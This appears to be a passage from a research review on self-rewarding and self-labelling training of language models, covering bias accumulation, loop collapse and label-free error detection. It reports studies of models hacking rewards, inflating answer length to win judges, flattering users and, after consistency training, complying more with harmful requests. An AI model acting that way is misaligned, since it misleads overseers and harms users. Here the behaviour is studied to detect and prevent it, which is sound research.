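Gautam, Shah and colleagues, in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), studied a quirk that nobody had deliberately trained into Gemma 3 27B. When a user repeatedly rejects its answers without giving a reason, the model begins to write as if it were distressed, and more so with each turn. Bias-augmented training with calm responses as targets removed the pattern, while activation training and two similar methods made it slightly worse. However, the bias-augmented training also made the model worse at refusing dangerous requests. Gautam and colleagues think it had learned to stay calm and keep helping, even when it should refuse.

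The same kind of training can also entrench a persona, at least when the training targets display that persona and the method aims to preserve it. *OSPD* (2026) describes a method for role-playing models in which a copy of the model with a full character profile teaches a copy with only a brief one. The method gradually removes traits from the second copy's prompt, so the model has to store them in its weights. The trained model drifted out of character more slowly in conversations of up to 60 turns.

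Simply repeating self-training may strengthen traits less. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) covers seven planted traits, including sycophancy, a mystical tone and superstitious optimism, in models that train on their own outputs over several cycles. Repeating an idempotent operation has no further effect, so the title implies that the later cycles usually left the traits about as strong as they were.

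Training might also pass on a quirk through labels that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. They found this "subliminal learning" reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. If this also happens in self-training, a developer could read every label and find no trace of the quirk.

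It is unclear how general subliminal learning is. The paper's title attributes it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Africa and Mani planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth flaw, also using LoRA, but fewer than 20 percent of their 25 attempts produced a measurable preference. Their data paired number sequences with a question about the model's favourite animal, always answered "owl", so this was not a close replication. Preference labels would probably carry less of a hidden signal than the number sequences, because each label is only a choice between two answers.

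## Whether errors grow when a model judges its own answers repeatedly

Africa and Mani's sycophancy results come from a single round of consistency training. A developer could repeat the process, with each new model labelling the data for the next, and a bias too small to matter in one round might add up over ten. Most of the evidence on this comes from self-rewarding training, in which a language model writes answers, scores them and learns from the scores.

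### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method with Llama 2 70B. They first trained the base model on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of scoring that agreed with human rankings. The loop then ran as follows:

1. **Answer.** The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. **Judge.** The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5 against written criteria such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times and takes the average.
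3. **Pair.** The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
4. **Train.** The model learns from these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO minimises

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability a fixed reference model gives to it, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The quantity r is an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more probable.

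After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. Its scores also matched human rankings in 81.7 percent of comparisons, up from 78.7, although it had seen no new examples of scoring. This is evidence that a self-judging model can become a better judge. But its answers also grew to 2.3 times their original length. Yuan and colleagues noted that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, and they left open whether the model was exploiting this.

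Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the same loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They reported an ordinary win rate against GPT-4 Turbo and a length-controlled one, which reduces the advantage an answer gets from being long.

| Rounds of self-rewarding | Average length | Win rate (percent) | Length-controlled win rate (percent) |
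|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,549 | 16.1 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 1,916 | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 2,446 | 27.2 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 2,871 | 28.4 | 24.0 |

The ordinary win rate rose in every round, but the length-controlled rate rose only in the first and then fell most of the way back. A weaker Mistral model's length-controlled rate also rose, from 10.7 percent to 12.6, and then returned to 10.7. The first round of self-judging improved both models, but the next two rounds mostly made their answers longer.

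### How a constant bias accumulates

Answers can keep getting longer even if the judge's bias toward longer answers stays the same. The loop compares a model's current answers only with one another, so a length that stood out in the first round is ordinary by the third, and the judge then favours even longer answers.

Suppose a model's answers average L_0 = 200 words. In each round the preferred answers are longer than average by a share a = 0.1, and training moves the average up to match them. Suppose also that something pulls the length back by a fraction k of the distance it has already moved from the start. The average after the next round is then

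L_(t+1) = L_t + a · L_t − k · (L_t − L_0)

| Pull towards the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 220 | 266 | 519 | No limit |
| k = 0.05 | 220 | 263 | 452 | No limit |
| k = 0.3 | 220 | 249 | 289 | 300 |

Length levels off only if k is greater than a, in which case it settles at L_0 · k / (k − a). All three cases look identical after one round, so a developer who tests only one round cannot tell whether the bias will settle.

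A penalty for drifting from the original model would pull answer length back down, as would a judge that marks down padding. A penalty for drifting from the previous round's model would only slow the growth. Growth would stop if all of a model's answers to a prompt became equally long, since the judge could not choose a longer one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, length grew by 24, 28 and 17 percent in successive rounds, but three rounds are too few to show whether it was levelling off.

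The same arithmetic applies to any trait that varies between a model's answers and that the judge consistently favours, such as flattery or a confident tone.

### The biases a model brings to judging

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which traits models favour in answers. A language model rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, so that the versions in each pair differed mainly in one trait. Four reward models and three chatbots then chose between the versions, and the researchers compared their choices with the majority vote of three people.

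Models chose the answer with more structure, such as a list, 89.5 percent of the time, and the longer answer 60.1 percent of the time. The preference for lists is less of a concern because people liked lists about as much, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15 percent of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The chatbots differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. The chatbot figures are the most relevant to self-rewarding because Yuan and colleagues' loop also prompts a chat model to judge answers.

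Some of these biases seem to start as slight patterns in human labels. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators preferred the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two used it. In the controlled pairs, the five traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. So a single round of training can turn a weak pattern into a strong preference before any loop begins.

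Developers have tried to remove such biases, with mixed success. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy. Several newer models penalise long answers so heavily that they sometimes prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one. If a model were trained repeatedly on such judgments, its answers would get steadily shorter. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge, so repeated training could teach a model to state its mistakes confidently.

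There is less evidence that models favour their own writing. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score answers higher or lower depending on how closely they resemble the style of particular language models. They also cite earlier work showing that reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes all the candidates, so a general preference for its own text would not favour one candidate over another. Self-preference matters there only if the judge favours the answers most typical of the model, which would make each generation of answers more uniform.

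### What the convergence theory proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop that runs entirely on this last kind of preference. Their reward is the model's own log probability for an answer:

r_t(y) = log π_t(y)

No judge reads the answer or applies any criteria. A round of training that fits this reward exactly raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, each round squares the odds, so a wrong answer that starts with a probability of 0.60, against 0.40 for the right one, rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 in three rounds. Majority voting on a single question entrenches mistakes in much the same way.

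Fu and colleagues describe a model's starting point by its condition number, κ_0, the average over prompts of 1 / π_0(y*), where y* is the model's own most probable answer. A model that spreads its probability over many answers has a high κ_0. They first prove that a single round can fail when κ_0 is large compared with the number of training examples n. Their main theorem covers T rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, it states that

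P[π_T(y*) ≤ 1 − δ] ≤ 1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. On the right, c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between that answer and the runner-up. The term with κ_0 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the effect of a poor start fades.

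The theorem does not refer to a true answer, so convergence means only that the model becomes confident, and a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they also call the result a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. That does not follow. The process erases the model's initial uncertainty, but exact training preserves which answer it favoured, because raising odds to a positive power never changes their order.

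The forgetting is also weaker than it appears from the formula. Because c is defined as the minimum over every round, including the start, κ_0 cannot exceed 1/c. The fading term is therefore never larger than the remaining one, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

### When the loop collapses

Experiments that check answers against an outside judge are less reassuring. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran three rounds of self-rewarding on four small models and had GPT-5 grade the results. On questions about safety, the three stronger models improved by a few points or less, while the weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent. The stronger models also declined when the researchers changed only the training prompts, so that the models' scores for their own answers became less reliable.

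The researchers then varied the judge's reliability by flipping a random share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct verdicts, and measured the effect on answer quality.

| Share of verdicts that matched GPT-5's at the start (percent) | Change in answer quality after three rounds (points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8 (no flips) | +2.3 |
| 80.6 | +0.3 |
| 72.1 | −13.3 |
| 17.0 | −78.3 |

Self-rewarding went from helpful to harmful while most of the model's verdicts were still correct. This turning point differs between models and tasks, so 80 percent is not a general threshold.

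A control experiment separated the harm done by the wrong labels from the harm done by the loop. Two versions of the model shared the first round of training. After that, one version's judge kept changing with the model, as in ordinary self-rewarding, while the other's stayed frozen. When 72.1 percent of verdicts were correct at the start, the shared round lowered quality by only about half a point. Quality then fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. When 17.0 percent were correct at the start, the further falls were 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one.

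This is the most direct evidence that repetition can turn a nearly harmless error into a serious one. The flipped verdicts were scattered rather than coherent. In mathematics, scattered mistakes mostly cancelled out within an update, but here they did lasting damage, apparently because they made the judge worse and it then mislabelled answers in the next round.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by the weights that answering and judging share. Let g_answer be the gradient of the loss on the answers and g_judge the gradient of a loss that measures how badly the model judges. A small training step of size η on the answers changes the judging loss by approximately

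−η · (g_judge · g_answer)

If g_answer and g_judge point in broadly the same direction, a training step that improves the model's answers also improves its judging, which could explain the improvement that Yuan and colleagues saw. If wrong labels make g_answer point away from g_judge, the step makes the judge worse. The proof covers only one step, and the researchers leave the behaviour over many rounds to future work.

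The theorem and the collapse are compatible because Fu and colleagues measure a model's confidence in its own answers, while Zhu and colleagues measure quality by an outside standard. The loops also use different rewards, so the collapse does not test the theorem. But it does show that developers whose models score answers by judging them cannot rely on the theorem to rule out a similar collapse.

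Label-free elicitation has a similar weakness. Some of the simple methods that Shrivastava and colleagues tested collapsed on large training sets when the model generated new labels between updates. Accuracy fell to about 50 to 55 percent, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Keeping one set of labels fixed prevented the collapse, much as stored votes did in mathematics. But with fixed labels, the methods didn't improve with the extra data, and on small training sets one method did significantly worse than it did with new labels.

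Shrivastava and colleagues' attempt to reproduce Internal Coherence Maximization provides less direct evidence. Label accuracy on Alpaca climbed to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46. The decline happened within a single search, not over rounds of training, though each new label depended on earlier ones, as in the loop. The researchers considered it unfair to report only the peak, because without true labels nobody would know when to stop the search.

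### Methods meant to slow the drift

One group of remedies looks for disagreement between judges and trains less on the labels in dispute. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the current model with the one from the previous round. Both rank five answers to every prompt by DPO's implicit reward, which worked better in models of this size than asking for a score. The method calculates the share C of pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, and then minimises

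L = C · L(best over worst) + (1 − C) · L(worst over best)

This loss is lowest when the model prefers the top-ranked answer with probability C. If C is 0.73, for example, training pushes the model towards 73 percent confidence instead of certainty. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks after two rounds.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
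| Before self-rewarding | 49.35 | 80.24 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 40.08 | 80.71 |
| CREAM | 50.51 | 83.37 |
| Outside reward model, helped by true answers | 59.35 | 82.12 |

CREAM kept Llama 2 from collapsing but barely improved on the starting model. On Llama 3, it beat even training with the outside reward model. Under plain self-rewarding, successive versions of Llama 3 ranked fewer than half of the pairs the same way, so much of what CREAM suppressed was probably noise.

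If both versions of a model share a constant bias, such as favouring long or flattering answers, their rankings agree, so C stays high and training continues at nearly full strength. By the last round of CREAM, successive models agreed on 92 percent of pairs, yet Wang and colleagues report that their rankings were correct at most about 70 percent of the time. The two figures may come from different pairs, but they suggest that the models agreed on many mistakes. CREAM's performance also declined sharply when Zhu and colleagues altered the training prompts.

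Zhou and colleagues compare a model's verdict when prompted to choose the better of two answers with the same model's implicit reward under DPO. Under plain self-rewarding, the two judgments disagreed on about half of all pairs. Zhou and colleagues train the model so that the two judgments agree confidently, and they use only the pairs on which this happens. They also average over several judging prompts and subtract a penalty for length.

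Over three rounds, this raised the length-controlled win rate of the weaker Mistral model from 10.8 to 24.9 percent, while plain self-rewarding produced no gain. Labels on which both judges agreed were also more accurate than those of either judge alone. But average length still doubled, from 953 to 1,941. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the length penalty began in the second round, length rose in the first round and then stayed close to 2,100. This resembles the invented case with a strong pull. Here the pull was the length penalty, which came from people who already knew that the judge favored long answers. Agreement between two judges in one model offers no such protection against a bias nobody has identified, because both judges may share it.

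Another approach protects the judge directly. At the start of each round, Zhu and colleagues measure which changes to the weights would alter the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, then halve the part of every update that points in those directions. In ordinary self-rewarding, Llama 3.2 3B ended at 84.4 percent with this method and 45.4 percent without it, down from 88.6 percent at the start. The method lowered the stronger models' scores by at most 0.3 points. Like freezing the judge, it limits new damage to the judge but preserves any biases the judge started with.

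Repetition does much less harm when the labels come from outside the model being trained. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which a large, fixed reward model labelled the latest answers in place of human annotators. A smaller reward model learned from these labels, and a language model was trained to score well with the smaller model. The gap between the two reward models' scores shrank from round to round but never closed, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

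The most reliable version kept all earlier labels and restarted the language model from its original weights in every round. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, a model that had learned to exploit the reward often failed to recover, even with fresh outside labels.

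## Whether the error can be noticed or corrected without true labels

A developer who could see a model's mistakes growing could stop training, freeze the judge or pay for outside labels. But researchers nearly always detect such mistakes by comparing the model's answers with true labels, which a developer who relies on self-labelling does not have.

### Decisions that normally use true labels

Accuracy often rises and then falls during self-training, so when to stop matters. In their experiment with school problems, Qiu and colleagues identified the peak only by using the reference answers.

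Researchers also use true labels to choose settings. For contrast-consistent search (CCS), Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer where the method worked best on ordinary mathematics problems, and they used true labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true". Wen and colleagues used no validation data to set the weight α in Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They adjusted it by how fast the search ran, though a fast search is not necessarily accurate.

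Choosing a method is also hard, because none works best on every dataset. Ensembles of PCA probes resisted political leaning on LIAR but failed on Civil Comments, while bootstrapping did the reverse. Results also depend on the mix of training examples, which a developer doesn't know without labels. In another test by Canavan and colleagues, CCS and PCA probes trained only on wrong mathematics solutions did about as well as probes trained on a balanced set, or better, but probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse. The peer prediction method in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores one model's answer by how well it helps to predict another's. It doesn't use true labels, but the researchers needed them to check that it worked.

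*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) came close to working without true labels. The researchers trained small models to resist pressure from users and used the flip rate to decide when to stop training. The flip rate is the share of true-or-false questions on which the model changes its answer when the user states an opinion. A model that gives the same answer to every question never flips, so its score is perfect. Phi-3-mini collapsed in this way, and the stopping rule selected the collapsed version. The researchers noticed because accuracy had fallen to about 50 percent, and they picked an earlier version by hand. Counting how often the model answered "true" would also have exposed the collapse, but only to someone who knew that the correct answers were not nearly all the same.

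None of these decisions has a label showing what people would want on reflection. A developer could ask people to judge a sample of replies today, but their answers would reflect their present opinions, including any they would later give up. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure of self-labelling may therefore stay "silent" until it causes serious harm.

### Why confidence is a poor warning

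If a model's scores became less extreme on questions it could not answer, developers could use them as a warning. That did not happen when Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims. Their measure was the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / (½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²)

where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for the average of each. Suppose a method scores half the mathematics solutions 1 and half 0. If it scores every political claim 0.5, its relative confidence is 100 percent. If it scores half the political claims 1 and half 0, the figure is 50 percent.

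None of the methods without true labels for the task reached 60 percent, even those that ranked the mathematics solutions well. Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to the summary by Canavan and colleagues. CCS separated the mathematics from the politics, which lowers the measure through its last term but doesn't show confidence in any political view. That failure results partly from mixing two such different kinds of text. A probe trained on true labels did well, but the researchers had identified the political claims in its training data by giving them a target of 0.5. Anyone copying this remedy would have to know in advance which questions have no clear answer.

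Agreement between several models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

which matches their estimate. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

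Low agreement among answers is still a useful sign that they may be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among repeated samples from one model can be a better predictor of correctness than agreement among different models. But the answers from one model can be less accurate, because resampling it reproduces its errors. High agreement therefore can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Discussion among models may not reveal it either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims after exchanging views.

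### Adding easy examples or combining predictors

One proposed correction is to train on easy questions that people can label and hope the model applies the same concept to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one; random guessing scores 0.5.

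When at least 99 percent of the unlabelled training sequences were safe, as they might be in practice, the probe trained on numbers scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, and no other method exceeded 0.75. But the same approach scored only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. It also followed political leaning on LIAR and was overconfident about the political claims. Combining the easy labels with the CCS loss did not reliably solve these problems.

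Easy examples help only if they distinguish the intended concept from others that would fit the same labels. The examples Africa and Mani used to induce sycophancy were correctly labeled, but the user was always right, so the labels fit both "agree with the user" and "agree with the correct answer". To rule out sycophancy, people would need to include cases where they know the user is wrong.

Another correction combines many unsupervised predictors, in the hope that some of them track the right concept. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 probes and weighted them in two ways. Consensus weighting counted a probe positively if it agreed with the ensemble on more than half of the examples, and reversed its answers otherwise. If most probes track political leaning, this strengthens the error. The other method gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled questions, so a probe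 with an AUROC of 0.8 on them got about seven times the weight of one with 0.6. Ensembles sometimes improved the results, but no version worked across all the tests.

Using a different model has also had limited success. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three models on competition mathematics questions, taking a majority vote over 16 responses to each question. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43 percent of cases, so choosing differently among them could not have corrected the rest. They then generated eight more responses and replaced the vote if enough of these agreed on another answer.

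More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A more accurate second model also corrected errors, but the two models together were not shown to do better than the second alone. Running a program brings in some evidence from outside the model, but no program can calculate which of two replies a person would prefer on reflection.

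### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to overturn a wrong majority without an answer key. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Most people Prelec and colleagues asked wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected most others to get it wrong. The researchers compare this with a question that most people get right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The table gives the percentages from their simplified model, in which everyone reasons perfectly from what they know.

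| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67 | 67 |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67 | 67 |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83 | 83 |
| Share of yes predicted by those who answer yes | 86 | 50 |
| Share of yes predicted by those who answer no | 71 | 25 |
| Average prediction | 81 | 42 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions, so any rule that uses only these must give both the same answer and get one wrong. People's predictions of how others will vote can be used to distinguish the questions. In the model, everyone knows that 95 percent of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67 percent if it were not. They don't know which is the case, so their predictions fall between the two figures. The actual share is 67 percent, below the average prediction, which makes "no" surprisingly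 popular. For Columbia, the two possible shares are 67 percent if it is the capital and 17 percent if it is not, so the actual 67 percent is above the average prediction, which makes "yes" surprisingly popular.

Across 490 questions put to human groups, the method made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest on state capitals, at 48 percent, and smaller on general knowledge, at 14 percent. Prelec and colleagues note that the method can find only the answer best supported by the evidence respondents have. If no respondent knows that Harrisburg is the capital, their predictions won't reveal the mistake.

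### Surprising popularity in language models

Results with language models are mixed. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) shows that surprisingly likely responses are more truthful on TruthfulQA. But Ai, Pan and colleagues prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) that, in their setting, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority voting.

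A case with two answers and equally accurate models shows why. Ai and colleagues don't ask the models for predictions. They estimate them from how often the models agree across all questions, after shuffling the answer options. If each model is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a model that answers A expects another to answer A with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that answers B expects this with probability 0.42. If 60 percent answer A, the average prediction is

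0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A is then both the most popular answer and the surprisingly popular one, as any majority answer would be. The predictions contain no information specific to the question, whereas people could predict that others would wrongly answer Philadelphia. The independence assumption also rules out a misconception that the models share, although Ai and colleagues extend their results to a more general setting.

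Mytsyk and colleagues did ask for predictions on each question. They sampled 64 responses to a true-or-false question on which the user had stated a view. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". Its reward was

log(actual share of its answer / predicted share) + a score for accurate prediction

The predicted share is an average over all 64 responses. Suppose 40 of the 64 responses (62.5 percent) answer "true", and the predicted share for "true" is 80 percent in every response. "True" then scores log(0.625 / 0.8) ≈ −0.25 and "false" scores log(0.375 / 0.2) ≈ 0.63, so training makes "false" more likely. Asking about people may help with popular misconceptions, because a model can correctly predict that a myth is widespread even when many of its own samples call it false.

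On SmolLM3-3B, this training cut the flip rate from 23 to 4 percent and raised accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 percent. Rewarding correct answers worked about equally well. But the flip rate rose slightly in three of the other four models. It did not rise in the fourth, a Phi-3 model, but the researchers chose that model's stopping point by hand. They ran each experiment once, with 100 test questions. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions also cut the flip rate, by 14 points, a result their theory does not explain. So it is unclear how much of the improvement came from surprising popularity.

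The method cannot correct an error on which every response agrees. If all 64 responses say "true" and predict 100 percent, each earns a reward of zero, so training does not favour any other answer. This is still better than a majority-vote reward, which would reinforce the unanimous answer.

### Checking for entrenchment

In their experiments, Africa and Mani compared answers' scores with their flaws before training, and they suggest that developers do the same. If high-scoring answers are flawed more often, selection will strengthen the flaw. The check works only if people, or a judge they trust, can recognise the flaw.

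Africa and Mani mostly found no such link, yet training still changed their models a great deal, so finding no link does not show that training is safe. They therefore warn developers not to assume that choosing from more candidate answers makes training safer.

A developer could also plant a known flaw and see whether self-labelling removes it. This requires a description of the flaw, examples that teach it and a test that detects it. The results may not carry over to another model size, since reward hacking mostly shrank in Africa and Mani's smaller models but grew in their largest. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones, and developers can only plant persona quirks they have thought of. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* suggests a similar test for groups of models, in which developers measure how far a model drifts towards claims known to be false.

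Planted flaws also let researchers compare sources of labels. In a model trained to hack rewards, Africa and Mani replaced a quarter or half of the self-made labels with labels from the original instruction-tuned model, which did not have the planted flaw. This reduced reward hacking further, whereas labels from a stronger, 70-billion-parameter model weakened the improvement. A developer using this remedy would need to know which earlier model was free of the flaw, and could not just pick the most capable one.

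Africa and Mani recommend auditing both before and after consistency training, especially when the model's size changes. Their results on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, support this. The flawed models' average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. An audit before training would have missed this change. An audit afterwards can catch it, but only if someone tests for that behaviour and can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

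They also recommend removing sycophancy first, through supervised training or human feedback. Their evidence for this is indirect. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but they planted sycophancy in both and did not remove it from either before consistency training. The advice is also hard to combine with ICM, which normally labels with a base model. Yang and colleagues also found that supervised training can be a major source of sycophancy. Developers who follow the advice would need training examples in which people know that the user is wrong, and a test to confirm that the sycophancy is gone.

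### How much human input is enough

Wen and colleagues propose that people write the principles, let ICM do the labelling, and then check how the model interpreted the principles. For these checks they suggest scalable oversight, a set of techniques that help people supervise work they could not easily judge alone, such as having a model point out errors in an answer. This takes far less human work than labelling every comparison, and it gives people a way to notice when the model has misinterpreted a principle.

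The sceptics' experiments suggest that checking matters more than writing a clear prompt, since most methods still sorted the LIAR statements by politics when given one. Canavan and colleagues want developers to test methods on datasets with such difficulties, though they accept that real tasks may have unforeseen ones. Hossain and colleagues likewise advise using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

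Which trusted examples people choose may matter more than how many they have. Suppose a principle tells the model to prefer the accurate reply, and the user is wrong in 5 percent of comparisons. Labels that always side with the user would then be 95 percent accurate. In a random sample of 100 comparisons, about five labels would be wrong, and a reviewer might dismiss them as ordinary mistakes. In fifty comparisons where the user is known to be wrong, every label would be wrong, and the flattery would be obvious. A few labels can also correct a model. Mahbub and colleagues raised accuracy on Nigerian opinions by more than thirty points with true answers to four well-chosen questions.

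Having people check a sample of the labels works for factual errors they already suspect. When the labels are supposed to reflect what people would prefer after careful thought, reviewers can check whether the labels follow a principle as they understand it now, but they may share the model's mistake. A developer could get closer to their considered views by having them judge a small set of replies, hear the strongest objections and relevant facts, and then judge again. Comparing the model's labels with both sets of judgments would show whether it had learned the reviewers' first impressions or their considered views, at least on the questions they had time to discuss.
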